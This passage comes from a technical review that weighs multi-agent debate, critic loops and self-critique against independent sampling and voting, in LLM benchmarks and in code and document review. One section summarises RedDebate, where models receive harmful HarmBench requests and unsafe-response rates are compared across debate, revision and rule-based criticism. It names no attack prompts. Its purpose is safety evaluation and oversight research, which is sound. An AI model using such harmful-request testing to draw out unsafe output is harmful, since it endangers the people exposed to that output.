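| GSM8K (school maths) | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate clearly beat a single agent on every task except arithmetic, where most models were already near 100%. It had no advantage over the vote. The differences on the first three tasks were within noise, and on CommonsenseQA the vote scored 2.3 points higher (p = .011).

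Both methods generated about the same number of tokens, but debate used 3.4 times as many in total because of the re-reading. The formula above gives a ratio of four if the question is so short that A is negligible. Debate also took 1.6 times as long on a workstation with two graphics cards. Because debate used more tokens and time, a tie counts against it.

#### Two errors that looked like results

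Ferreira and colleagues initially found that debate scored 1.84 points lower than sampling when both used the same sampling temperatures. Nearly all of this gap arose because five of the models write tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per turn, so their transcripts filled the context window and left no room for a final answer. The scoring program counted the empty answers as wrong. With a larger window, the gap shrank to 0.06 points.

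On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, debate instead led the vote by 3.2 points across the 23 models, although the lead was not significant. The software had limited eight reasoning models to 4,096 tokens per answer, and the independent samples often hit that limit in the middle of a derivation. Debaters could finish sooner by starting from each other's answers. Once every model had its full token allowance, debate was 0.6 points behind the vote, with an interval from −2.2 to 1.0.

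Either fault could just as easily distort an experiment on review. A debate about a large pull request fills the context window sooner than one about a school maths problem, and an empty list from a reviewer that failed looks the same as one from a reviewer that found no problems.

#### Mixed teams and assigned characters

Mixing models generally did not make debate better than voting. Ferreira and colleagues formed 80 teams of three different models and compared debate with voting over nine independent answers. Debate scored 1.04 points lower (95% interval 0.52 to 1.61), and 0.93 points lower on a second set of problems. With teams of four models, the two methods were level. Debate did better in some cases, including a 0.44-point lead in teams made up entirely of strong models. That lead is small, but it is the most relevant result for anyone using better models than these.

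The transcripts show that the exchanges did correct mistakes. Agents changed a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 4.0%. Nearly all of the gain came from the first exchange, when the agents first read each other's answers. In ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% before any exchange to 87.2% after one, then stayed between 87.0% and 87.5% for up to three more. But voting over more independent answers was as accurate as debate when both used the same number of generations.

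Teams of agents given characters, such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles or a Soviet-era bureaucrat, scored lower than plain debaters on school maths and everyday knowledge. Three nearly identical characters lowered scores more than three very different ones. These results don't count against asking one reviewer to look for security holes and another to check performance, since those instructions concern the task.

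### Debate at an equal token count

Ferreira and colleagues compared debate and independent sampling at the same number of generated answers, so their debates used more tokens overall. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi instead compared the two methods at the same number of tokens. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, held a three-round debate on each of 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Each debate used 19,571 tokens on average, enough for about 22 independent answers.

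Debate reached 56.7% and the vote 58.1%. The difference (debate minus vote) is about −1.5 points, with an interval from −6.5 to 3.5, so the experiment doesn't show which is better, but it makes a large advantage for debate unlikely. The vote had only 16 answers and so used fewer tokens than the debate. In a later run with 24 answers, the gap widened to 2.6 points.

In a control condition, each agent saw messages about a different question, cut or repeated to the same length. Accuracy was 55.0%, only 1.7 points lower than in the real debate, so relevant arguments helped this model barely more than irrelevant ones.

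Agreement was also a less reliable sign of a correct answer after debate. All five debaters settled on the same wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, whereas five independent answers were unanimous and wrong for 2.4%.

A mixture of agents, in which models answer separately and a further call combines their answers into one, did worse than debate. It scored 7.2 points below the vote at equal tokens, with an interval from 2.8 to 11.8. Combining answers resembles having a model merge several reviews, except that a merged review can keep everything the reviewers found instead of having to choose one answer.

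#### Equal limits, unequal use

Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, gave each method the same limit of 960 generated tokens per question. A model could use them for one answer, for three answers and a vote, or for a debate in which two agents spoke three times each before a moderator decided. They tested two 8-billion-parameter models on 300 MuSiQue questions, which require combining several facts, and 150 GSM8K questions.

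| Questions and model | One answer | Vote of three | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, Llama 3.1 8B | 39.7% | 40.3% | 43.7% |
| MuSiQue, Ministral 3 8B | 48.3% | 49.0% | 47.0% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.3% | 83.3% | 60.7% |
| GSM8K, Ministral 3 8B | 90.7% | 74.7% | 79.3% |

Debate scores highest in one of the four rows. In that row, it got 47 questions right that the vote got wrong, and 37 wrong that the vote got right, a difference that chance could easily produce. Debate also used far more of its allowance. On MuSiQue, the median debate generated between 422 and 518 tokens, depending on the model, and the median vote between 26 and 117. Because the vote used less compute, the result is weak evidence that debate does better with the same amount.

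On GSM8K, Llama lost more than 20 points by debating, which is far too much to be noise. The debaters' opening answers were limited to 192 tokens, which may be too short to work through the arithmetic. Ministral's debate beat its vote but lost to a single answer. The vote scored 16 points lower than the single answer, and Hu and colleagues suspect that the sampling temperature was wrong for arithmetic, so beating the vote is weak evidence for debate. Their text and table also give different MuSiQue scores for Ministral.

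### Earlier comparisons, read again

Many early papers on groups of agents compared them only with a single answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi extracted 516 group configurations, including debates and other designs, from nine published studies, one of them by Choi and colleagues. In the studies that reported both a single answer and a vote over several samples as baselines, the group beat the single answer in 123 comparisons. In 53 of these, it did not beat the vote. Most of those 53 leads over a single answer were within noise.

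Compared with repeated samples or an alternative with a matched budget, the groups scored 4.2 points lower on average and did not score higher in 74% of 474 comparisons. They scored lower on average in all eight studies that made such a comparison, by 0.7 to 7.3 points. In the ninth study, which compared accuracy at roughly similar cost without matching individual questions, groups scored 2.0 points higher.

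These averages describe only the nine chosen studies. Six of the nine were designed as sceptical audits, and one of them supplied 180 of the 516 configurations. The results also vary widely between studies. In a model that allows for this variation, the odds of a right answer are 18% lower for groups than for the baselines, but the predicted range for a new study runs from 40% lower to 13% higher. A win for debate in a well-run experiment would therefore not be very surprising.

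### Product photos

One such win appears to come from *MADIAVE* (Huang and Caragea, 2025). For each of 1,610 test items, a model saw a product's photo and title and chose from a list the value of an attribute that the title does not state, such as the shape of a pendant. A single answer from GPT-4o was right 85.68% of the time, and a vote over ten answers was right 86.69% of the time. Two copies of GPT-4o that debated for five rounds, also ten calls, reached 87.91%.

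Debate and the vote use the same number of calls, but debate uses more tokens because the debaters also read each other's explanations. A bigger problem is that the 87.91% exactly equals the average of the best-round scores for the five product categories, and nobody knows in advance which round will be best. A separate table by Huang and Caragea gives 86.83% for the same two agents and five rounds, although its category scores average 87.21%. A fair score for five rounds is one of these lower figures, which reduces debate's lead over the vote from 1.2 points to between 0.1 and 0.5. Scores from repeated debates with GPT-4o had a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. Five agents with two rounds, also ten calls, scored 86.15%, slightly less than the vote.

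The evidence for debate is stronger when the debate is shorter. Two agents debating for two rounds need only four calls, and they scored 87.42%, or 87.52% on average over three runs. That is 0.7 to 0.8 points more than the vote scored with ten calls, and the debate very probably used fewer tokens too. But the lead is about a dozen products, Huang and Caragea report only one score for the vote, and the short debate was the best of the seven debate settings they compared. The result is therefore promising but not firm. The short debate took GPT-4o 8.0 seconds, compared with 3.7 for a single round.

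The gains were largest on a few attributes where single answers did badly. For the size of a product, GPT-4o's score rose from about 27% to 54% during the debate. Voting can't do much in such a case because it returns the most common answer, which is wrong. In a debate, an agent that points to a measurement in the product's title gives the other a reason to change its answer. But this only works if the agents can recognise the better reason. When two copies of Phi-3.5, a much weaker model, debated the same attribute, their score fell from 38% to 14%.

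### Safer answers to dangerous requests

Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2025), in *RedDebate*, report a much larger effect. They gave models harmful requests from the HarmBench collection and measured how often LlamaGuard, a safety classifier, flagged the responses as unsafe. Three models debated for three rounds. In the best version, a fourth model, GPT-4o-mini, asked them critical questions. The table gives the results for one group of three small open models.

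| Method | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|
| One response | 44.4% |
| Five independent responses, average | 42.7% |
| Five independent responses, safe if any one is safe | 29.7% |
| One model revising its own response | 37.0% |
| Debate | 34.7% |
| Debate with a questioner | 28.9% |
| One model criticising its response against written rules | 8.3% |

Asad and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from mutual correction, not extra samples. Sampling five responses did use more tokens per model than the debate, and with about 400 prompts, a 14-point gap is well beyond noise. The 28.9% even includes first-round responses, which the models wrote before any exchange.

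But the average of five responses is a weak baseline, because averaging more samples cannot make a typical response safer. Independent samples help only if something selects among them, and here nothing did. If a checker could always pick out a safe response where one existed, five samples would leave 29.7% unsafe, practically the same as the debate. A real checker would use compute and make mistakes, so that figure is the best case for sampling.

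Much of the improvement also doesn't require a second debater. Revising alone lowered the rate from 44.4% to 37.0%, and ordinary debate lowered it by another 2.3 points. The questioner accounts for the remaining 5.8 points. Asad and colleagues report that a weaker open model in this role still helped, so the gain doesn't depend entirely on GPT-4o-mini.

The lowest rate in the table is for a single model with a list of rules. Debate did better than the rules on HarmBench only after Asad and colleagues added a memory of earlier mistakes, which in one version blocked dangerous requests before the models saw them. On CoSafe, a set of less direct requests in the form of conversations, 5.8% of responses were unsafe in a debate with a questioner, compared with 11.2% with the rules. For reviewers, the nearest equivalent to those rules is a checklist, which a team should try before using debate.

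### When one success is enough

All these votes depend on the majority being right, but in the programming contests that Dong and Shigida used, one correct attempt is enough. They compared repeated independent attempts with an agent that could write, run and debug code in one long session. No models debated, but the agent, like a debater, could either build on earlier work or start afresh.

Dong and Shigida found that independent attempts solved more problems than agents at every budget, whether measured in dollars or calls. This was true even though the agents had prompt caching, and splitting the money among three shorter agent sessions didn't close the gap. One recurring fault in the logs was that agents kept trying small variations of an approach that could not work, which a fresh attempt might avoid.

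Dong and Shigida derive a rule for choosing between methods. If a method succeeds with probability p and costs c dollars, the best one under a large enough budget has the highest value of

−ln(1 − p) / c

Suppose a quick attempt costs $0.10 and succeeds 20% of the time, while a long session costs $0.60 and succeeds 60% of the time. If p is the success rate, −ln(1 − p) divided by cost is 2.2 per dollar for the quick attempt and 1.5 for the long session, so quick attempts are the better use of the money. Six independent quick attempts cost the same $0.60 as one long session, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74%, compared with 60% for the long session.

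In review, p differs from issue to issue, so the best method can differ too. Suppose an exchange uses as much compute as three passes and, generously, finds each issue with probability 0.5. In the 20-issue example, it would find 10 issues on average, fewer than the 11.6 that three passes find. But it would find 2.0 of the four hard issues, compared with only 0.2 for the passes. None of these experiments measured whether real exchanges are better than passes at finding hard issues, because they all score one answer per question.

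### What carries over to review

The results apply most directly to checking a single finding, which several checkers can either vote on or debate. They suggest that a vote among independent checkers should be about as accurate as a debate among the same models and use less compute, as long as each checker is right more often than not. That condition may fail for some findings, as it did on the product-size questions. For example, checkers may tend to miss a real bug in code that looks harmless. More votes would then make the wrong verdict more certain, while an argument that cites the faulty line might change it.

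The search for issues has no shared answer to vote on, and in the 20-issue example a majority vote kept fewer real issues than a single pass finds. The success of voting on exam questions is therefore no reason to vote on findings, nor is it direct evidence for taking their union. The contest experiment comes closest to testing a union, but only because the contest site acts as a perfect checker that uses no inference compute.

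Ferreira and colleagues included one open-ended task, in which models wrote biographies of 40 computer scientists and other models checked the claims against reference articles. Of the claims the checkers could settle, 64.6% were correct in nine independent biographies pooled together, and 55.6% in the biographies from a debate. They attribute part of the gap to pooling, since one bad draft matters less among nine. The comparison measures precision but not recall, which a review also needs. A pool of nine drafts might do better or worse on recall for quite different reasons.

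In review, a right change also does not always offset a wrong one. On an exam, an agent that corrects one answer and spoils another ends up with the same score. But in a security review, withdrawing a report of a real vulnerability can do far more harm than removing a false alarm does good. The ratio of 7.6% to 4.0% that Ferreira and colleagues measured is a clear net gain on an exam, though a security team might reject it.

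Debate adds proportionally fewer tokens when reviewing code and reports than when answering exam questions. Exam questions are short, so most of what a debater reads is other debaters' output. Code and reports are much longer, and on a 20,000-token artifact the re-reading adds 30% to the total instead of tripling or quadrupling it. At equal tokens, a three-by-three debate then competes with 11 independent passes, which find 16.1 issues in the 20-issue example, compared with 15.6 for nine passes.

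A further experiment by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives little support for splitting a long artifact among reviewers who then confer, although doing so would save reading. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B each saw only part of the evidence for choosing among four candidates. After a debate, they were right 18.2% of the time, which was better than a vote over the same partial views but worse than guessing. One copy that saw all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time and used about a thirtieth of the tokens.

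Most of the debating models in these new experiments are small, and none of the experiments used a leading model of 2026 to compare debate with a matched vote. Ferreira and colleagues chose small models because the best ones have too little room for improvement on exams. That obstacle doesn't apply to review, where even the best models have plenty of room to improve at finding issues.

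## Experiments that count issues in code and documents

No published experiment appears to have given adversarial debate and independent passes the same amount of compute and then counted the real issues each found, so any claim about which is the better use of compute for review rests on indirect evidence. Most review experiments compare their method only with a single pass or attempt, a weakness that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also notes in papers on debate. Song's *More Rounds, More Noise* comes closest to a fair test. In it, a second fresh pass did slightly better than an exchange of questions and answers, but nobody in that exchange attacked or defended a finding.

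Software engineers made a fairer comparison about thirty years ago, with human reviewers.

### Meetings and second readings

In a traditional software inspection, several reviewers each read a document alone and then meet to go through it together. Votta (1993), in *Does Every Inspection Need a Meeting?*, found that across 20 design inspections at AT&T, an average of about 5% of the faults first came up at the meeting. The reviewers had already found the rest while reading alone.

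A later AT&T study of more than 100 code inspections seemed to contradict this. Meetings contributed 33% of the faults on average, though many added none and some added as much as 80%. When McCarthy, Porter and colleagues looked for the reason in *An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings and their Alternatives*, some developers told them that they used their time alone only to get to know the code and left the search for faults to the meeting. Field notes covering 40% of the inspections showed that only 30% of the faults first found at meetings came out of a visible group discussion. Many of the rest may have turned up because people were looking at the code a second time.

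Experiments with models face the same problem when a critic searches a second time. McCarthy and colleagues dealt with it by having some teams do a second reading instead of meeting. Teams of three graduate students inspected two requirements documents, one for a water-level monitor and one for a car's cruise control. The documents had 42 and 26 known faults, respectively, none of them planted. Each reviewer first read alone, and then some teams met while the members of others searched alone again. Each session lasted up to two and a half hours. For the teams that didn't meet, the result was the union of the members' lists. A third set of teams took no notes in the first session and did all their fault-finding at the meeting.

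Porter ran the experiment with 21 students and later with 27 professional developers. His summary on a University of Maryland page reports that the teams without meetings found more faults, solely because they found more new ones in their second session. He found no convincing evidence that meetings were better at finding any particular fault, although they did suppress false positives. Johnson and Tjahjono's *Does Every Inspection Really Need a Meeting?* (1998) agreed with these results. In a case study of about 3,000 industrial inspections, those without meetings did as well as those with them.

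Teams can also lose faults at meetings. In *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, 48 graduate students in 16 teams read requirements documents alone and then met. The new faults they found at the meetings were offset by faults that a member had already found but that never reached the team's list. This resembles a reviewer withdrawing a correct finding, though in a meeting the person may just forget to mention it.

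In N-fold inspection, which Martin and Tsai proposed in 1990, several teams inspect the same document without contact. They expected different teams to notice different faults. Schneider, Tsai and Martin (1992) tested the method in *An experimental study of fault detection in user requirements documents* by giving nine teams a document with a known number of planted faults. This is close to combining the faults found in nine independent passes, except that each team also holds its own meeting.

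In the results for people, as in the theory for models, further searching raises recall and discussion mainly raises precision. But the human second reading wasn't a fresh pass, because the reviewers remembered the first. People also get tired and may find it hard to read the same specification twice in a week, whereas a model in a new session carries over neither memory nor fatigue. A meeting also takes everyone's time, while a critic's reply might use much less compute than another full pass.

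### Findings in pull requests

Qiu and Gill's Adversarial Review, in which a critic assesses a reviewer's findings, is the only one of the recent systems that its developers tested against independent reviewers on a list of findings. They ran it on 100 pull requests from SWE-PRBench, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 for all the agents. GPT-5.2 then compared the output with human reviewers' comments.

| Method | F1 |
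|---|---|
| One reviewer | 0.495 |
| Two independent reviewers | 0.503 |
| Three independent reviewers and a model that combines their reviews (MARS) | 0.501 |
| Reviewer and critic, original prompts | 0.457 |
| Reviewer and critic, evidence required | 0.533 |

With the original prompts, the exchange did worse than a single reviewer. When the critic raised a real bug and then gave in, the exchange had an F1 of 0.286, while MARS caught the bug and scored 0.667. Requiring evidence for objections moved the exchange from last place to first.

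Its lead over two independent reviewers is only 0.03, and Qiu and Gill give no margin of error. They wrote the new prompts after studying failures on this benchmark and then scored them on the same 100 pull requests, so the prompts may suit those pull requests better than others. They also didn't require the independent reviewers to cite code in a similar way, so the results don't show whether the gain needs a critic or just a stricter standard of evidence.

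Qiu and Gill report only F1, so the result also doesn't show whether the exchange found more issues. If recall stayed at 50%, for instance, a rise in precision from 51% to 57% would produce the whole gain. Going from one reviewer to two barely changed F1, but the second reviewer could still have found several more issues while adding a similar proportion of false alarms. All five scores also depend on an incomplete list of human comments.

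The compute budgets were unequal, because the reviewer and critic can go through up to five rounds, whereas the two independent reviewers each make one pass. Qiu and Gill plot the median tokens per task and point out that no method they tested both used fewer tokens and scored higher than theirs. That is true of any method with the highest score, however many tokens it uses. A closer comparison would use the same number of tokens for more independent passes and a checker. Adding reviewers alone might not close the gap in F1, since MARS, with three reviewers and a fourth model to combine their work, scored about the same as two reviewers.

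#### A model that looks again

Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) built *CR-Bench* to measure whether a review catches a bug that developers later had to fix. They started from fixes in popular Python projects and traced each faulty line back to the pull request that introduced it. They kept only bugs that a careful reader could have caught at the time. The checked version has 174 pull requests, each with one known bug.

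The experiment had one model review the change either in a single pass or in a self-critique loop, which prompted it to look for bugs it had missed and refine its existing comments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then classified every comment as a hit on the known bug, a valid suggestion about something else, or noise. The counts below are estimates based on the published percentages.

| Model and method | Known bugs found (of 174) | Comments | Valid suggestions | Noise |
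|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one pass | 47 | 1,320 | 1,060 | 220 |
| GPT-5.2, self-critique | 57 | 1,120 | 680 | 380 |
| GPT-5-mini, one pass | 32 | 910 | 650 | 230 |
| GPT-5-mini, self-critique | 48 | 1,500 | 670 | 790 |

Self-critique raised GPT-5.2's recall from 27.0% to 32.8%, but the ratio of useful comments to noise fell from 5.11 to 1.95. Pereira and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between finding bugs and keeping developers' trust. For GPT-5-mini, the ratio fell from 2.89 to 0.91, so with self-critique the smaller model produced more noise than useful comments. Pereira and colleagues suggest that small models have difficulty answering that there is nothing more to find.

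GPT-5.2's list became shorter. It contained ten more of the known bugs but about a third fewer valid suggestions, and the noise still grew by three quarters. So the loop dropped findings as well as adding them. Some of the lost suggestions may have been real issues, but their loss doesn't affect the recall figure, which covers only one bug per pull request.

Pereira and colleagues had one model reread its own review in a loop, with no opponent, and compared the result with a single pass. A second independent pass would have matched the loop's recall if it had caught about 8% of the bugs that GPT-5.2 missed the first time. That is plausible but not certain. In Song's experiment, a second fresh pass found 19% of the planted errors that the first had missed, but in the benchmark of old repositories by Paina and colleagues, four further runs together found only about 13% of the missed bugs. Pereira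 and colleagues did not give the two methods equal budgets, so the extra bugs could come from self-critique or just from more reading.

### Programs that work after a review

Other experiments test whether a program works after its author has acted on the review. The result includes the effect of the fixes, so it is useful to a team that wants working code. It is a less direct measure of the review itself, because an author may misunderstand a correct finding or ignore a false one without harm.

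Qiu and Gill measured this on 105 competitive programming tasks from the benchmark LiveCodeBench. Without review, 77% of the programs passed the tests. Revising them once made no real difference, with 77% passing after comments from one reviewer and 75% after comments from two independent reviewers. MARS reached 82% and Adversarial Review 87%. (They also report 85% for MARS in their text, but the five-point gap they state between the two systems matches the 82% in their table.) Four of the five tasks that separate the two systems were hard.

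Adding a second independent reviewer didn't lead to better programs, which is discouraging for independent redundancy. But the systems also differed in how often they could revise. With one or two independent reviewers, the main agent edited its program once. MARS allowed a second round of review, and Adversarial Review continued until the reviewer found nothing wrong and the critic agreed. Some of Adversarial Review's advantage may come from the extra attempts to fix the program. To separate the effect of those attempts from that of the review method, Qiu and Gill would have had to let the independent reviewers read each new version as well.

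On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from Python projects, Claude Code solved 71.6% by itself, 72.6% with MARS and 75.2% with Adversarial Review. Adversarial Review solved 18 more problems than Claude Code alone and used about 4.5 times as many tokens. Each method would have taken over 300 hours to run, so Qiu and Gill tested only these three and left out the two independent reviewers. They also didn't compare Adversarial Review with several separate attempts by Claude Code using the same number of tokens. That comparison would need a way to choose the best patch, but any team using separate attempts would need one too.

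#### Three changes in one result

GitHub's Rubber Duck shows how easy it is to confuse the causes of an improvement. GitHub released it in April 2026 for Copilot CLI, its command-line coding agent. When a Claude model is doing the work, a GPT model reads its plans, code or tests and returns a short list of concerns. GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent* describes it as a built-in critic that gives constructive feedback and leaves all changes to the main agent. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot CLI gets a second-opinion feature built on cross-model review* reports that the concerns include poorly supported assumptions, edge cases, and conflicts with other parts of the code.

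GitHub tested Rubber Duck on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of large programming problems. With GPT-5.4 as critic, Claude Sonnet 4.6 closed 74.7% of its gap with the stronger Claude Opus 4.6. On problems that span at least three files and usually take 70 or more steps, Sonnet scored 3.8% higher with the critic, and on the hardest ones 4.8% higher. In one example, Rubber Duck found that a proposed scheduler would start and immediately exit without running any jobs. In another, it found a loop that overwrote the same entry each time, which dropped three of four categories from every search without an error message.

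These are real bugs worth catching, but the benchmark result doesn't show why the critic helped. Sonnet alone differs from Sonnet with Rubber Duck in at least three ways:

| What changes | A control that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| A second model reads the work | Sonnet criticises its own work in a fresh session, with the same prompt and budget |
| That model has a critic's role | GPT-5.4 reviews the work independently, without seeing Sonnet's reasons, at the same cost |
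| The system uses more compute | Sonnet spends the same extra money on longer work or further attempts |

GitHub reports none of these controls. It argues that a model reviewing itself keeps the blind spots of its own training, which is reasonable, but only the first control could test that explanation. It would also help to test GPT-5.4 on the whole task alone, because the critic might be the better programmer on some of these problems. Ferreira and colleagues found some evidence that exchanges are more productive between different models. In their debates on exam questions, mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, while teams of identical models overturned 42.9%. But voting over independent answers was still at least as good as debate in most of their comparisons.

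The 74.7% figure is also hard to interpret without the underlying scores. If Opus led Sonnet by four percentage points, closing three quarters of the gap would mean a gain of three points. The post omits the critic's cost too, so a buyer can't tell whether using Opus alone would be cheaper.

In May, GitHub (2026) extended the feature so that a Claude model can criticise the work of a GPT model, and added the newer GPT-5.5 as a critic for Claude. If tests in both directions showed that each model improved with the other as critic, the benefit would be harder to attribute to one model being stronger. GitHub's announcement includes no scores for either change.

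Copilot also determines when to request a critique, and GitHub designed it to do so sparingly, so some of the benchmark runs may have included little or no criticism. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends checking that the agents interacted before comparing outcomes, since a system with several agents can still work like a single agent. It also recommends replaying the single-agent workflow on the same tasks, with the same number of trials, before adding debate.

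### Tests that catch planted bugs

Planted bugs allow a more exact count if a program can check whether they were caught. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (Otterson, 2026) uses mutation testing to do this for tests that a model writes for existing code. Mutation testing makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small deliberate bug. A set of tests kills a mutant if at least one test fails on it. Mutants that survive contain bugs that the tests missed.

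In Otterson's loop, Claude Sonnet 5 writes a first set of tests, and the mutation tool lists the mutants that survive. A critic gets this list, including the exact change in each mutant, and writes tests to kill the surviving mutants. The tool then reruns all the tests. The loop stops after four rounds, or earlier if two rounds in a row produce no new kills. Tests that fail on the correct program don't count, so the critic can't score by writing a test that fails on everything.

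The first experiment covered five Python modules, but one gave no usable result for the loop. On the other four, a single attempt killed 192 of 303 mutants. The loop killed 297, including all 192 that the single attempt killed, and cost roughly six times as much. Each method started from its own first set of tests, and those sets vary a lot. On one module, repeated first attempts killed 69, 168, 50, 62 and 65 mutants. Some of the loop's lead may therefore have come from a luckier start.

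Otterson removed this problem in a second experiment and published its plan before running it. Claude wrote five initial test sets for each of the four modules. Otterson froze each set so that every version of the loop started from the same tests and surviving mutants. Claude as critic then killed 78% of the survivors on average, with an interval from 59% to 94%. The results ranged from 99% on one module to 50% on another, where it killed five of the ten survivors every time.

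This is good evidence that the critic's rounds improve the tests. It is weaker evidence about review, because the critic knows exactly where each remaining bug is, whereas a code reviewer has to notice bugs without being told where they are. Running the tests also decides every result, so nobody can argue the critic out of a correct one. The first model doesn't reply to the critic either, so the loop is not a debate.

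The baseline is also a frozen set of tests with no further compute. Otterson didn't compare the loop with pooling several independent sets. A fair comparison would spend the same amount on each. A first set cost about $0.11 on average and Claude's critic rounds about $0.56, enough for five more sets. On the packaging module, the five frozen sets killed 29, 32, 35, 36 and 45 of 69 mutants. Pooled, they would kill at least 45, and more if the other sets kill any that the best one missed. The loop with Claude as critic started from one set and killed about 60 on average. The sets are public, so anyone could count how many mutants the pool kills without paying for another model call.

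#### A different critic, and a false result

Otterson also tried GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, as the critic. From the same starting points in the second experiment, it killed 523 mutants and Claude killed 457. Its rounds cost $2.01 in total, and Claude's cost $11.14, mostly because Claude wrote almost seven times as many tokens. GPT's criticism cost about $0.10 per run, no more than one additional first set of tests.

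Of the 66 extra mutants that GPT killed, 39 come from a single run in which Claude's first reply had a formatting error and its second hit the output length limit. Otterson therefore treats the result as a comparison of two working setups, which doesn't show that a critic from another company is better in general. On the module where Claude always stopped at five, GPT killed more every time, even in the runs where none of Claude's replies failed, so the difference there may reflect the models' abilities.

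The output limit had caused a much larger error in the first analysis of the first experiment. A limit of 16,000 tokens had cut off Claude's longer replies, and the software had recorded those rounds as killing no mutants. This made GPT appear to be a far better critic (p = 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶). With a higher limit, the difference shrank to five mutants, which is not significant.

An adversarial review of the finished analysis found this error after every automatic check had missed it. A later adversarial review of the manuscript, by a different model, found that the methods had started from different tests, which led to the second experiment. Both were serious issues in a real document, but there was no independent pass for comparison, so another careful reading might have caught them too.

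### Scores for whole documents

*TriAdReview* (Zhou, Dai and Ling, 2026) comes closest to a full debate, with objections, replies and a judge, but it gives no count of issues. In the experiment, DeepSeek v4 Pro wrote technical documents. One reviewer model challenged the design as a devil's advocate, and another looked for ways it would crash or lose data. DeepSeek could accept or reject each suggestion. If it rejected a suggestion, a model other than the reviewer that made it decided the dispute. DeepSeek then revised the document, and the process ran for two rounds.

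The experiment covered five tasks, each run five times, and two models scored the results out of 50. The main scorer gave the full system an average of 26.2 and DeepSeek alone 23.8, a gain of 10.1%. The largest improvement, 27.6%, was on writing a security audit. On requirements analysis, where a good document has to cover everything the client needs, the score fell by 7.5%. The completeness score for that task dropped from 4.4 to 2.8 out of 10, and the documents became 17% shorter. In one case, a reviewer had proposed cutting a module that the task required.

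Zhou and colleagues conclude that adversarial review helps to remove bad content but harms coverage. This fits the risk that a critic will delete real issues from a review, and the reviewer's instructions to challenge and simplify could explain why. When they later told this reviewer to look for missing requirements instead, the gap narrowed but didn't close. However, only one of the five tasks was mainly about completeness, and the completeness score rose by 1.6 points on the security audit. The design may also have contributed to the loss of coverage, because reviewers saw at most 3,000 characters of a document and couldn't always know what the rest covered.

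The scores are weak evidence. The main scorer was DeepSeek, which had also written the documents, and the second scorer was one of the two reviewers. The scores it gave rose by only 2.7%, which was not significant. Nearly half of the gain in DeepSeek's scores came from novelty, which matters little in a review, while average completeness rose by just 0.1 points. Nobody checked whether the security audits found more real vulnerabilities.

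The judging was not fully independent, because DeepSeek judged disputes over its own rejections of the second reviewer's suggestions. The judges sided with DeepSeek in 58.0% of the 212 disputes and with the reviewer in 15.1%, and the rest ended in a compromise. The results are not broken down by judge, so it is unclear how much this arrangement affected the outcome.

The full system cost about seven times as much per document, $0.117 instead of $0.017, and by Zhou and colleagues' own figures, each point of quality cost over six times as much. They argue that the improvement didn't come simply from spending more, but they didn't test spending the same money on seven separate drafts by DeepSeek, or on one draft that it revised by itself.

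### The comparisons side by side

The human inspections gave both methods the same amount of reviewers' time. The other experiments in this table did not equalize any resource between the methods. In each result, the method with an exchange, critic or self-critique comes first.

| Study | Outcome counted | Baseline | Budget matched? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCarthy and colleagues, with results from the University of Maryland | Known faults in requirements documents | Second individual reading | Yes, time | Fewer faults found with meetings, but meetings suppress false positives |
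| Song, *More Rounds, More Noise* | Planted errors | Second fresh pass | No, 4 calls against 2 | 60.7% recall against 62.0% |
| Qiu and Gill, pull requests | F1 against human comments | Two independent reviewers | No | 0.533 against 0.503; 0.457 with the original prompts |
| Qiu and Gill, programming contests | Programs that pass | Two independent reviewers | No | 87% against 75% |
| Qiu and Gill, SWE-bench Verified | Problems solved | One agent | No, about 4.5 times the tokens | 75.2% against 71.6% |
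| Pereira and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | Known bugs found | One pass | No | 57 of 174 against 47, with more noise |
| GitHub, Rubber Duck | Problems solved | Same agent without a critic | No | 74.7% of the gap to a stronger model closed |
| Otterson, first experiment | Mutants killed | One set of tests | No, about 6 times the cost | 297 of 303 against 192 |
| Otterson, second experiment | Surviving mutants killed | Same tests with no critic | No | 78% of survivors with Claude as critic |
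| Zhou and colleagues | Quality score out of 50 | One draft | No, 7 times the cost | 26.2 against 23.8; 30.2 against 29.4 from the second scorer |

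## Debate for a judge who cannot check the findings

Finding more issues helps little if the person or model reading the list can't tell real issues from plausible false alarms. The judge may be a maintainer who knows nothing about cryptography, or a cheap model judging the findings of an expensive one. Suppose the judge accepts 70% of real issues and 60% of false alarms. From one pass over the 20-issue example, the judge keeps 4.5 real issues and 2.4 false alarms, for a precision of 65%. From the union of nine passes, the judge keeps 10.9 real issues and 14.7 false alarms, and rejects 4.7 real issues. Precision is then 43%, only slightly above the unjudged list's 39%.

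Extra passes give this judge more claims to rule on but don't help it decide which are right. The good checker described earlier brought the same nine-pass list to 74%. Debate might bring a weak judge closer to that result because, as Irving and colleagues argued, a critic who points to one line gives the judge something small to check.

### Consultancy as the control

Experimenters usually test whether an opponent helps by comparing debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. In some versions, the judge can ask questions. Experimenters often assign the answer at random, so the consultant argues for a wrong one half the time. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to argue for. A reviewer that reports a finding and explains why it is real is in effect an open consultant.

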